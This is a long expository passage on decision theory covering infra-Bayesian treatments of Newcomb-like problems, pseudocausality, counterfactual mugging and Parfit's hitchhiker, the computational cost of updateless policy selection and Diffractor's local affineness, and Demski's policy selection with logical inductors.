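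The two policies differ only in how they respond to a full box, which an agent that always two-boxes never sees. Changing that unreachable response earns the agent $99 more. The response does become reachable once the agent adopts the better policy, so someone could still argue that only reachable behaviour matters. But to choose between the two policies, the agent has to consider a situation that one of them rules out.

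With a 1% error rate, both situations can occur under every policy. An agent that always two-boxes occasionally finds a full box, and one that one-boxes when it sees a full box occasionally finds an empty one. Neither policy's outcome distribution is consistent with the other policy, so pseudocausality no longer requires the bad outcome to be possible under the good policy.

### Representing a predictor by fixed predictions

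Infra-Bayesianism judges a policy by its worst case in a set of environments, but an ordinary environment can't depend directly on the agent's policy. To represent a predictor, Kosoy and Appel therefore use a set with one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. Each environment has a fixed prediction, whatever the agent's actual policy is. If the agent acts against that prediction, it gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.

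An environment that gives the agent any chance of an infinite reward is never the worst case, so it has no effect on how the agent rates its policy. Ideally, this leaves only the environment with the correct prediction. We can check this for an agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty:

| Fixed prediction | Perfect predictor | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $100 | Infinite |
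| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $100 | $99.01 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Infinite | Infinite |
| Always two-box | $1 | Infinite |

With errors, the worst case is $99.01, which is what the agent actually gets. If the prediction is that the agent always two-boxes, the box is still full 1% of the time, and the agent contradicts the prediction by one-boxing.

With a perfect predictor, the same false prediction leaves the box empty every time. The agent two-boxes, as predicted, and gets $1. It would have contradicted the prediction on seeing a full box, but it never sees one. Its worst case is therefore $1, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes. The device makes the two policies look equally good, even though this agent's policy earns $100 and always two-boxing earns only $1.

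One critic objected that the infinite rewards are artificial, since Kosoy and Appel add them only for the agent to disregard and might as well cross out the false predictions directly. Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't need the rewards. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, if the agent acts against the prediction, the probability of that branch disappears instead, and the remaining probabilities add up to less than one. The agent tries to minimise its expected loss, and missing probability adds nothing to that loss, so contradicting the prediction counts as the best possible outcome. These answers make the device less arbitrary, but they don't help with a perfect predictor, because the agent still has to reach the situation where it would contradict the prediction.

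### Exploration and infinitesimal probabilities

Kosoy and Appel offer two repairs for this. The first lets the agent explore. In a few rounds, a coin makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended. The predictor sees the coin but has a fixed prediction of the agent's intentions.

Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent intends to two-box whether the box is full or empty, and the coin lands on "explore". The predictor expects the coin to make the agent one-box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, but the coin makes it take both. Its intention contradicts the prediction, so the agent gets the infinite reward. With the coin, any false prediction about how the agent would respond to the box has a positive probability of being exposed.

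The second repair keeps the predictor perfect and changes what counts as possible. If the prediction is false, any positive error rate, however small, gives the agent some chance of the infinite reward, so its expected reward is infinite. At an error rate of exactly zero, its expected reward drops to $1. Kosoy and Appel avoid this drop with "surmeasures", which label each Nirvana history of probability zero as possible or impossible. A possible one gets an infinitesimal probability, which is smaller than any positive real number but still enough to make the expected reward infinite, so the false prediction is no longer the worst case.

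An agent needs neither repair if it uses an acausal hypothesis, which directly specifies what may happen under each policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that if such an agent is certain of a single policy-dependent environment, it makes exactly the choice that UDT1.1 would, provided that changes to its policy in the very distant future have little effect now. So one can state in their theory that unreachable behaviour matters. But one can't derive this from a set of environments that react only to actions, unless the agent has at least an infinitesimal chance of exposing a false prediction.

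### When the reward is finite

An infinite reward outweighs any cost, however unlikely the agent is to get it. A finite reward may not. Suppose that contradicting a prediction is worth N dollars, and return to the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full. If the predictor has a 1% error rate and wrongly expects the agent always to two-box, the agent expects to get

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N

A correct prediction is worth $99.01, so the false prediction is the worst case unless N is at least $9,802. With an error rate of one in a million, N would have to be about $99 million.

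With a smaller reward, the agent may still choose the right policy, but only by a small margin. At an error rate of ε, always two-boxing is worth (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 101. As long as the false prediction remains the worst case, the better policy is worth only ε × (N − 101) more. If N is $201 and the error rate is one in a million, this difference is a hundredth of a cent, although the policies' real payoffs differ by about $99. A trivial cost attached to the better policy would reverse the choice.

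Appel illustrates the difficulty with an agent that dies and faces judgement by the Egyptian god Anubis. Anubis lets it into the afterlife or has it devoured, depending entirely on what it would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. A false prediction could cost the agent everything, while its chance of contradicting Anubis is tiny. Appel's general condition for avoiding this problem is

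chance of contradicting the false prediction ≥ x × change in the outcome distribution

A contradiction is worth 1, and ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and x. The change in the distribution is the largest difference the false prediction makes to the probability of any event. In transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, mistaking the good policy for "always two-box" changes the distribution by 0.99 and has a 0.01 chance of being exposed. So x can be at most 1/99, which means a contradiction must be worth at least 99 times as much as any ordinary payoff.

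Repeating the game also helps. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem on when an infra-Bayesian agent can approximate the best policy in a repeated problem. The theorem requires, roughly, that the agent have some chance of contradicting any false prediction that makes it do worse than it could. At a 1% error rate, every round with the harmful false prediction removes 1% of the remaining probability. The extra losses therefore never exceed 100 rounds' worth, which is small when averaged over 10,000 rounds. With a perfect predictor, these rounds remove no probability, so the agent may lose the same amount in every round.

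### Sorting the standard problems

The original Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal even if the predictor is perfect. The agent can't see into the opaque box, so it always gets to choose, and its choice shows whether the prediction was right. Neither "one-box, $1 million" nor "two-box, $1,000" is consistent with a policy of making the opposite choice.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a test of an implemented agent on this problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which may be random, and is right with probability α. Always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the optimal policy as the researchers varied α from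 0.5 to 1. They had given it a model designed for Newcomb-like problems, so the test shows that it can optimise within such a model. The agent chooses without seeing what is in the opaque box, so the test doesn't involve any response that a predictor could prevent.

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the coin gives the agent an even chance of having to decide whether to pay. If Omega mispredicts that decision, the agent will expose the mistake half the time. With Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* assigns a loss of 0 to winning $10,000 and 1 to losing $100. In the worst case, the expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

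XOR blackmail has the same structure as the letter about the scandal. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000, and Omega's letter asks for $100. As before, payers get the letter only when nothing is wrong, and refusers only when something is. ("XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other, but not both".) Their expected results are:

Pay on receiving the letter: −0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −$199

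Refuse on receiving the letter: −0.01 × 10,000 = −$100

Paying does nothing about the termites, so refusing is better by $99. Both policies sometimes lead to the letter, and neither policy's outcome distribution fits the other policy. A refuser whom Omega mistakes for a payer would get the letter and contradict the prediction 99% of the time, compared with 1% for a payer mistaken for a refuser. Neither would be worse off because of the mistake, so the agent reaches the right answer without an enormous reward for a contradiction.

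Parfit's hitchhiker is different if the driver predicts perfectly. The driver then leaves every agent that would refuse to pay in the desert, and never leaves a payer there. An agent left in the desert never reaches town, so its actual behaviour is also consistent with a policy of paying. The hypothesis is therefore acausal, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in town even if it never gets there. If we represent the driver by fixed predictions, a payer may face the prediction that it will refuse, and it can't prove the driver wrong from the desert. Paying and refusing then have the same worst case, which is being left in the desert.

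Kosoy and Appel's rule is that perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent must make a good situation worse to make it possible. The hitchhiker gives up $10,000 in town to get there, and the agent in transparent Newcomb gives up $1 in front of a full box so that the box will be full. A false prediction keeps the agent out of the good situation, the only place where it could show that the prediction was false.

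The rule favours an agent that makes a bad situation worse in order to make that situation impossible. If the researcher wrongly predicts that the agent will pay, the virus comes out and the agent refuses, which contradicts the prediction. An agent that refuses can therefore ignore this false prediction, so it chooses to refuse even though it expects never to do so. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes a version of transparent Newcomb with the same structure, in which Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. One-boxing on an empty box would leave the agent with nothing, but the agent never has to do it.

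Under a strict reading, the perfect virus case also fails the pseudocausality condition. The outcome "no virus" is consistent with a policy of paying, but it happens only to refusers. If we make it possible for payers, as the condition requires, they may escape the virus, but their worst case is still a loss of $100 million, so an agent that judges by the worst case still refuses. In transparent Newcomb, the condition adds an outcome of $1 to a policy that otherwise guarantees $100, which lowers its worst case. A violation changes the decision only if the missing outcome is bad enough to become the new worst case.

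This gives the defender of reachable behaviour an answer to the virus case, but only if "reachable" includes situations the agent could reach if the predictor were wrong about it. The refusal matters because it rules out a course of events in which the virus is certain to be released and the agent pays. An agent that left the entry for the live virus blank, because its own policy makes the virus impossible, would omit the entry that protects it. By contrast, the hitchhiker's payment is an action it takes under its best policy, yet a pseudocausal hypothesis can't explain why it should pay a perfect driver.

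### Predictors that are almost perfect

The hard cases of transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker can arise even if every predictor makes some errors. Errors rule these cases out only if they sometimes put the agent in the situation where it could contradict a false prediction. A driver who occasionally leaves a payer behind but never picks up an agent he expects to refuse is an imperfect predictor, but a payer he mistakes for a refuser still can't prove him wrong. The hypothesis remains acausal because all his errors are in the same direction.

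Even when errors go both ways, making them rarer doesn't make the response less important. In transparent Newcomb, switching from "always two-box" to one-boxing on a full box increases the agent's average winnings by

99 − 199ε

The gain is $97.01 if the predictor errs 1% of the time. It is just under $99 if the predictor errs once in a million games, although an agent that always two-boxes would then see a full box only once in a million games. The gain changes smoothly as the error rate falls to zero, so an agent that knows the error rate has no reason to treat a perfect predictor as a special case.

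The rarity of errors matters to an agent that relies on contradicting false predictions for a finite reward. So even if all behaviour is reachable in practice, some of it may be too improbable for such an agent to give it the right weight.

### Refinements in game theory

Game theorists have a similar problem with behaviour off the path of play. A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that no one has to carry out. Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection, from 1965, requires each player's strategy to be a best reply in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, requires strategies to remain best replies when every player has a tiny chance of making each possible move by mistake.

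The virus case can be modelled as an ordinary game in which the researcher moves first and cannot read the agent's policy. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing. Subgame perfection therefore requires the agent to pay, so the researcher releases the virus. Trembles lead to the same result. If the researcher might release the virus by mistake, a policy of refusing costs the agent another $50 million whenever that happens, and brings no benefit as long as the researcher's strategy stays the same.

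An updateless agent also takes account of mistakes, but it reaches the opposite conclusion because the researcher's strategy changes with the agent's policy. The researcher releases the virus if the agent's policy is to pay, but only by mistake if its policy is to refuse, so an agent that refuses loses far less on average if mistakes are rare. A small chance of error makes the branch reachable in both calculations, but what the agent should do there depends on whether changing its response would also change the prediction.

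### Being too updateless

Kosoy has argued that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal, though she calls the matter debatable. In such a problem, an updateless policy can specify how the agent responds to an observation that its own assumptions rule out. Kosoy thinks an agent that observes something impossible under one hypothesis should discard that hypothesis and act on its others. Continuing to follow it would be "too updateless". She therefore proposed making pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem, but said the right standard might be weaker. Arbital's standard for updateless theories, which counts responses to any input, is much wider.

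Her argument is stronger when the agent expects to two-box. If that agent then sees a full box, it has reason to doubt that the predictor is perfect. But an agent that would one-box expects to see a full box, so seeing one gives it no reason for doubt. It can follow the best policy in transparent Newcomb without acting on assumptions it has refuted.

Kosoy later qualified her position for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory that treats the agent as part of the physical world. She said such an agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of perfect transparent Newcomb, but gave two other problems in which it might still depart from UDT.

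In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first presses button A or button B. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed, so the reward depends partly on what the agent would have done after pressing the button it chose not to press. A UDT agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent might two-box, because it regards the version of itself that presses the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

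The other problem adds a light that could be green or red but is always red. The agent sees the light, presses a button and plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if, given a green light, the agent would one-box after pressing at least one of the buttons. No policy can make the light green, so nobody will observe the response that Omega rewards. A UDT agent plans to one-box after green and two-box after red, and it collects the contents of both boxes. A physicalist agent might plan to two-box after either colour, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that it needed to revise all its assumptions about the world, including its belief about how Omega fills the box.

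## What it costs to compute a whole policy, and which assumptions reduce the cost

In most of the examples so far, the agent has only two or four policies and can find the best one by comparing them in a short table. UDT1.1 requires the same comparison in every problem, and the table soon becomes too long for any computer to search.

### Counting policies

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series considers an agent that acts over n steps, choosing from a set A of actions and receiving observations from a set O. The agent acts once before it has observed anything, and again after each observation except the last. With three steps and two possible observations, 0 and 1, it may have to act after seeing nothing, after 0 or 1, and after 00, 01, 10 or 11. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points. In general, writing |O| for the number of possible observations, there are

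1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(n−1) decision points

With two observations, the number of decision points is one less than |O|^n, and Diffractor rounds it to |O|^n. A policy that doesn't randomise picks one of |A| actions at each point, so there are about |A|^(|O|^n) policies. With two actions as well, the agent has 7 decision points and 2^7 = 128 policies over three steps. Over ten steps, it has 1,023 decision points and 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. An eleventh step would square that number and then double it. This growth is called double-exponential because the exponent grows exponentially.

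These figures exclude decision points that the agent's own earlier moves prevent it from reaching, because a policy and a string of observations together determine what the agent has done so far. Game theorists conventionally include those points, in which case three steps would contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and allow 2,097,152 policies.

UDT1.1's running time is the number of policies multiplied by the time it takes to evaluate one. Storing the best policy takes comparatively little space, since the agent can write down a ten-step policy as a list of 1,023 actions.

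### Why the number of policies is only part of the problem

An agent can have a huge number of policies and still find the best one quickly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same count of policies for a single agent in an ordinary environment that it can't fully observe. That agent can start at the last step, find the best action after each possible history, and work backwards, without comparing whole policies. Ten steps require only 349,525 choices between two actions, even including the self-closed branches. The method works because what the agent does after one history doesn't affect what happens after a different one.

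Once predictors connect the branches, the agent is more like a team whose members share a goal but can't talk to each other. Game theorists also describe such a team as one player with imperfect recall, who acts at one point without information it had at another. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study how hard it is to find the best strategy for a player with imperfect recall. One of their examples is an agent that acts both in the real world and in someone else's simulation, as happens when Omega predicts an agent by simulating it. The player's expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, because each course of events contributes its utility multiplied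 by the probabilities of the actions along the way. They also show that any polynomial is the expected utility of some game of this kind. Finding the best strategy can therefore be as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial.

If the player remembers everything, an algorithm can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Tewolde and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard even if the tree is only four moves deep and the player never has more than two actions.

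They measure difficulty against the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of steps, n. A search that takes exponential time in the size of the tree therefore takes double-exponential time in n. A shorter description of the problem doesn't generally help. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) considers two or more agents who share a goal but see different things, in an environment with a compact description. It proves that no algorithm can always find their best joint policy in polynomial time. According to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), the existing exact algorithms all take double-exponential time.

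### An environment that rewards only one policy

A policy-dependent environment can be more complicated than any of these games, because its response at every point may depend on the whole policy in any way. A complete description must give the probability of each next observation for every policy at every decision point. With two actions and two observations, that takes 128 × 7 × 2 = 1,792 numbers over three steps and about 1.8 × 10^311 over ten. Diffractor's general estimate, |A|^(|O|^n) × |O|^(n+1), is also double-exponential. An agent therefore could not even read the description of a typical environment of this kind, let alone find the best policy for it.

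With so much freedom, there is an environment for each policy that rewards only that policy and punishes all others, like a combination lock with one dial for each decision point. If an agent can evaluate policies but can't inspect how the environment works, each failure rules out only one policy. On average, it would need about 64 attempts to find the right policy among the 128 possible over three steps. Over ten steps, it would need to try about half of the 9 × 10^307 policies.

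Improving one response at a time doesn't help either. Of the 127 wrong policies for the small lock, only seven differ from the right one in just one response. If the agent starts from any of the other 120, changing any one response leaves it with the same terrible outcome.

An agent that knew the combination would not need to search. If it knows only that it faces one of the 128 locks, and considers them equally likely, every policy has a 1 in 128 chance of success. The agent then has no reason to prefer any policy. It can prefer one only if its prior gives more weight to some locks than to others.

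Diffractor concludes from this that updateless agents in general need a detailed account of how the environment responds to policies in order to pick a good one, even though they seem to need very little data because they settle their policy before observing anything. A learning agent would gather that information from experience, but UDT1.1 needs it in the prior or in the statement of the problem. This requirement is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging, where Omega's rules fit into a few sentences that the agent accepts as true. In a general environment over ten steps, the equivalent is a table of 10^311 numbers, and the theory doesn't explain where the agent got it.

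One objection is that a sensible prior would give the locks almost no weight. Diffractor would agree, but this restricts the environments that the agent takes seriously, and we still have to choose which restriction to use. He predicts that if anyone finds a prior that makes updateless agents perform well, it will favour a much smaller class of environments with some structure that the agent can exploit.

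### Local affineness

Diffractor proposes assuming that the environment's responses to different parts of the policy add up. Suppose the policy assigns a probability to each action at each history. An environment is locally affine if, after every history, the probability of each possible next observation is an affine function of the policy's probabilities, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of them.

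The definition is easiest to see with two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. Write π(k) for the probability that the agent takes action 1 at history k. Then

probability that 1 comes next after h = c_h + the sum, over all k, of m_h(k) × π(k)

Here c_h is the probability of observing 1 after h if the agent would always take action 0. The weight m_h(k) is the change in that probability if the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 at k. The weight is fixed, so switching at k changes the probability by the same amount whatever the agent does elsewhere.

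In counterfactual mugging, Omega's response is an affine function of π(tails), the agent's probability of paying on tails. If Omega never errs, the agent's probability of getting $100 after heads equals π(tails), so c_h is 0 and the weight is 1. If Omega is right 56% of the time, that probability is 0.44 + 0.12 × π(tails).

To describe a locally affine environment, we no longer have to say how it responds to each whole policy. We need only say how each action at each history affects each observation after each history. With about |O|^n histories where the agent acts and |O|^n whose next observation it may affect, this takes about |A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers. For two actions and two observations, the counts are:

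| Steps | Policies | Numbers to describe a general environment | Numbers to describe a locally affine environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 1,792 | 256 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 133 billion | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10^307 | about 1.8 × 10^311 | 4,194,304 |

The last column uses Diffractor's rounded formula, which slightly overstates the count. The description still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a computer can easily store four million numbers.

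Local affineness rules out any environment whose next response depends on a combination of choices. One example is the lock with seven dials, which a randomising agent opens with a probability equal to the product of seven probabilities. Some environments without predictors also fail the condition. Suppose a door opens only if the agent presses the correct button twice in a row, and the agent's observations don't record what it pressed. The probability that the door opens is the product of the probabilities of the two presses, which isn't affine.

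We can fix this case by letting the agent observe whether each press was correct. An agent that has seen "correct button pressed" then opens the door with the same probability that it makes the second press, and one that has seen "wrong button pressed" can't open it. The probability of the next observation is affine after either history.

Diffractor distinguishes two versions of the condition. In a strong locally affine environment, the formula must give a valid probability for every policy. In the weaker version, the results must add up to one, but some may be negative or above one. The weaker version is useful for approximation because an environment that responds smoothly to the policy looks affine for policies close to some default, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. An agent that knows its default policy can therefore treat almost any environment as locally affine,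 provided it considers only small changes to that policy.

Such an approximation can fail on the lock. If the default is the right combination, turning any one dial lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0. The affine approximation therefore gives each of the seven dials a weight of 1 and adds up the losses, so it predicts a success probability of 1 − 7 = −6 when all seven are wrong. If the default has two or more wrong dials, the approximation gives every dial a weight of 0, so the agent has no indication that the combination matters.

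The strong version excludes such weights. For any history h, if the agent chooses action 1 wherever the weight is positive and action 0 everywhere else, the resulting probability is c_h plus all the positive weights, which can't exceed 1. If the agent does the reverse, the probability is c_h minus the total size of the negative weights, which can't be below 0. So the sizes of all the weights add up to at most 1. If an environment's next response depends equally on all 1,023 decisions in a ten-step problem, no single decision can change its probability by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

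### Using influence measures to choose an action

Diffractor calls the sizes of these weights the influence measure of h. They measure how much the action in each situation affects what happens after h. If k has an influence of 0.03 on h, switching the action at k changes the probability of the next observation after h by three percentage points. The sign of the weight gives the direction of the change.

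An agent can use the signed weights to work out whether to take action 1 more often at k. For each history h, it multiplies three quantities: the prior probability of reaching h, the effect of k on what comes next, and how much that difference is worth. It then adds the results:

gain from more of action 1 at k = the sum, over all h, of P(h) × m_h(k) × [V(h1) − V(h0)]

V(h1) is the agent's expected utility if it observes 1 after h, and V(h0) is the same for 0. The sum includes causal effects, where h comes at or after k, retrocausal effects, where h comes before k, and acausal effects, where h is in another branch.

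In counterfactual mugging, the agent considers paying $10 on tails. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and paying on tails raises the probability of the $100 reward on heads from 0 to 1, so the heads branch contributes 0.5 × 1 × $100 = $50. The tails branch contributes 0.5 × 1 × (−$10) = −$5. The total is $45, the same as the value of the policy of paying.

When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the effect of an action at k through history h can't be greater than P(h) multiplied by the influence of k on h. An agent can therefore ignore histories that are very improbable or that it hardly influences. Diffractor also suggests a rough test that compares the prior probability of the agent's present situation with the influence of its choice there on the first observation. If the probability is much higher, the ordinary consequences of the choice probably dominate, and if it is much lower,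 the retrocausal effect on the start of the tree probably dominates.

Parfit's hitchhiker shows why this is only a rough test. If the driver predicts correctly 999 times in 1,000, paying in town raises the probability of getting there by 0.998. An agent that expects to refuse reaches town with probability 0.001, so the retrocausal effect dominates. An agent that expects to pay reaches town with probability 0.999, which is so close to 0.998 that the test is inconclusive. The full formula resolves this case because it includes the stakes. For this agent, the rescue is worth 0.998 × $990,000 and the payment costs 0.999 × $10,000, so paying yields a net gain of about $978,000.

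In a strong locally affine environment, the rough test also limits how many times the agent should expect, in advance, to let the start of the tree control its decisions. The influences on the first observation add up to at most 1. If the agent lets the start control its decision only in situations whose probability is lower than their influence, the probabilities of those situations add up to less than 1. That sum is the expected number of times this happens, so the expected number is below 1 however long the problem is. In a sufficiently improbable history, it might still happen at every step.

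### When UDT1.0 is enough

UDT1.0, which considers only the present action, doesn't always find the best policy even in a locally affine environment. This is because adding up effects on the probability of each observation is not the same as adding up effects on expected utility.

Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game. An agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. If the monster is unprepared, the agent wins 1, and otherwise it gets nothing. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the agent's probability p of fighting. Each of these probabilities is affine in p. But the agent's expected utility is

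(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The p² appears because p affects both how often the agent fights and how likely it is to win each fight. The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16. Whether the agent gains by fighting slightly more often depends on how often it already expects to fight.

UDT1.0 is sure to find the best policy if expected utility is itself affine in the policy, so that each decision point makes its own separate contribution:

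expected utility of π = a constant + the sum, over all k, of a contribution that depends only on π(k)

The agent can then find the best action at k without any beliefs about its behaviour elsewhere. In the notation of UDT1.0's score, V(a, r) − V(a′, r) is the same for every r. The agent also needs no beliefs about r if only the size of this difference varies and the same action always scores higher. In the hitchhiker case, for example, the gain from paying is about $998,000 for an agent that expects to refuse and $978,000 for one that expects to pay, so paying is better either way.

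When only the observation probabilities are affine, a UDT1.0 agent still needs beliefs about the rest of its policy, because P(h), V(h1) and V(h0) in the formula for the gain all depend on what it does at other points. Influence measures describe how the agent's choice affects each observation, but not how likely the agent is to reach the relevant history or how well it will use the result.

### The two-copy game again

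Dai's two-copy game is a natural test, because the payoff depends on a combination of responses. In the version with a single agent, the agent sees "1" or "2" with equal probability and wins if its output differs from what it would have output on the other number. Let p be its probability of outputting B on "1" and q its probability of outputting B on "2". If it sees "1", its chance of winning is

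p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = p + q − 2pq

The game as stated is not locally affine, because the effect of the response to "1" depends on q. Switching from A to B on "1" raises the chance of winning by 1 if q is 0 and lowers it by 1 if q is 1.

The repair that worked for the door also works here. If the agent first observes its own output, its chance of winning is 1 − q after "1, B" and q after "1, A", and both are affine. The repaired game meets even the strong condition. But the repair only moves the interaction into the expected utility. With a total payoff of $20 for different outputs, the formula gives a gain of 20 × (1 − 2q) for outputting B more often on "1". The agent still can't tell whether this gain is positive without a belief about what it outputs on "2".

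The same repair makes the labelled version of the $100 and $200 game locally affine, but "always A" remains a local optimum. So local affineness makes an environment simpler to describe but doesn't solve the coordination problem that led Dai to UDT1.1.

We could make even the combination lock locally affine by adding enough steps. After the agent's last real decision, the environment could reveal the dials one at a time, each with a probability that depends on a single response. This would add 1,023 steps to the ten-step lock, and the enlarged tree would contain about 9 × 10^310 histories. The assumption therefore saves computation only if no more than a few responses can combine to produce each result.

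### Settling for a local optimum

The best policy is still hard to find, so Diffractor proposes using gradient ascent to look for a good one. The agent starts with an estimate of its own policy, calculates which small change would help most, revises the estimate and repeats. He also describes a simpler version, in which the agent calculates the gains once and takes the action it would benefit most from taking more often.

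In the Surprise Game, this simpler agent fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes the safe reward. It can't be confident that it will fight or that it won't, because either belief would make it do the opposite. If it learns to predict itself well, its estimate should settle near 1/4, and it will fight about a quarter of the time without using random numbers.

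Diffractor expects gradient ascent to work well in practice because a policy has so many adjustable parts that there is usually some way to improve it. This is the most speculative part of his argument. Having many decisions doesn't help if they form separate coordination problems. Suppose an agent faces ten independent copies of the $100 and $200 game, each with its own pair of labels. It can settle on A or B in each one, which gives 1,024 local optima, only one of which is the best policy, and each further copy doubles the number of local optima.

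Local optima can also be hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that the policies passing a test like Taylor's, in which the agent changes one action and holds everything else fixed, are exactly those that satisfy the standard conditions for a maximum under constraints. Gradient methods can therefore search for them. But finding one to very high precision is as hard as any problem in the class Continuous Local Search, whose hardest problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. If the agent can meet the same observation more than once and considers changing its response at every occurrence, finding a policy that passes the test is NP-hard.

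An agent that accepts a local optimum can reduce its table further. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* suggests that the agent could estimate how much each action helps overall, without working out the action's effect on every other situation. For example, an agent might know from experience that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, without knowing exactly which situations go better. With these estimates, the table needs only about |A| × |O|^n numbers, or 2,048 for ten steps.

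Even that table would contain more than two quadrillion entries after fifty steps. If the agent could group similar situations into a manageable number of types, the growth would be only polynomial, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do the grouping. A later post in *UDT1.01* suggests instead that the agent work out an estimate only when a question about a particular action and situation comes up. Diffractor planned to give the complete algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the contents page of *UDT1.01* lists only the first five.

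## When to fix the policy, and what to leave to later reasoning

Even an agent with a small enough table has to decide when to fill it in. It can't tell what an entry is worth without calculating, and calculating gives it new information. If it settles its policy after very little thought, it relies on poor estimates and fails to foresee many of the situations it may face. But if it thinks for longer, it may learn something that makes it reject a bargain it would have done better to accept in ignorance.

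This happens in counterfactual mugging if Omega replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2, so paying is worth $45, as before. An agent that has calculated the digit and found that it is even sees only a cost of $10. The two agents have made the same observations of the outside world, but one has thought for longer. Decision theorists call this kind of coin a "logical coin", and uncertainty about calculations one hasn't done "logical uncertainty".

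### Choosing early and acting late

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposed that an agent think briefly, choose a policy, then think for much longer and feed the results into that policy. His procedure relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it runs. The inductor treats the probabilities as market prices and, according to *Logical Induction*, sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

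The agent faces a series of separate problems, and on the nth it can run the inductor for n stages. It also has a function f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. The procedure is then:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) stages.
2. Use its probabilities at that stage to estimate the expected utility of adopting each available policy, and choose the best.
3. Run the inductor on to stage n.
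4. Give the chosen policy the inductor's later probabilities as input, and take the action it returns.

With a base-2 logarithm, the agent chooses its policy for the millionth problem after about 20 stages and acts after a million.

A policy here is a program, not a table with an entry for each observation. One program leaves the decision to later reasoning by taking whichever action has the highest expected utility under the later probabilities. Another pays Omega when asked and otherwise does the same as the first. Each program covers every set of beliefs the agent might end up with, even though nobody has listed them. So the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, but it needn't know in advance what it will do in each case.

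Demski's agent occasionally explores by adopting a random policy, at times that the early inductor can't predict. Otherwise it might never discover that a policy it has rejected is better. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that outputs either 5 or 10 and gets that number as its utility. If a trader with most of the market's money bets that 10 would turn out badly, the agent may always output 5. The trader then never loses the bet, because the agent never outputs 10. Demski's agent sometimes tries 10, so it eventually learns that 10 is better.

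### Where the stopping time matters

In the mugging with the digit of π, suppose the inductor works out the digit at stage d. If f(n) is below d, the agent chooses its policy while both cases still look about equally likely. Paying then looks $45 better than refusing, so it adopts a policy of paying. By stage n it may know that the digit is even, but it pays anyway. If f(n) is above d, the agent knows the digit when it chooses its policy, and it refuses.

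With a slower-growing f, the agent can pay on easier digits too, but it has to choose with worse beliefs. Suppose that after very few stages the inductor gives only a 5% probability to Omega being honest about the $100. Because it chose too early, the agent values paying at 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2.50 and refuses. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off, in which an agent that pays on easier logical coins also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

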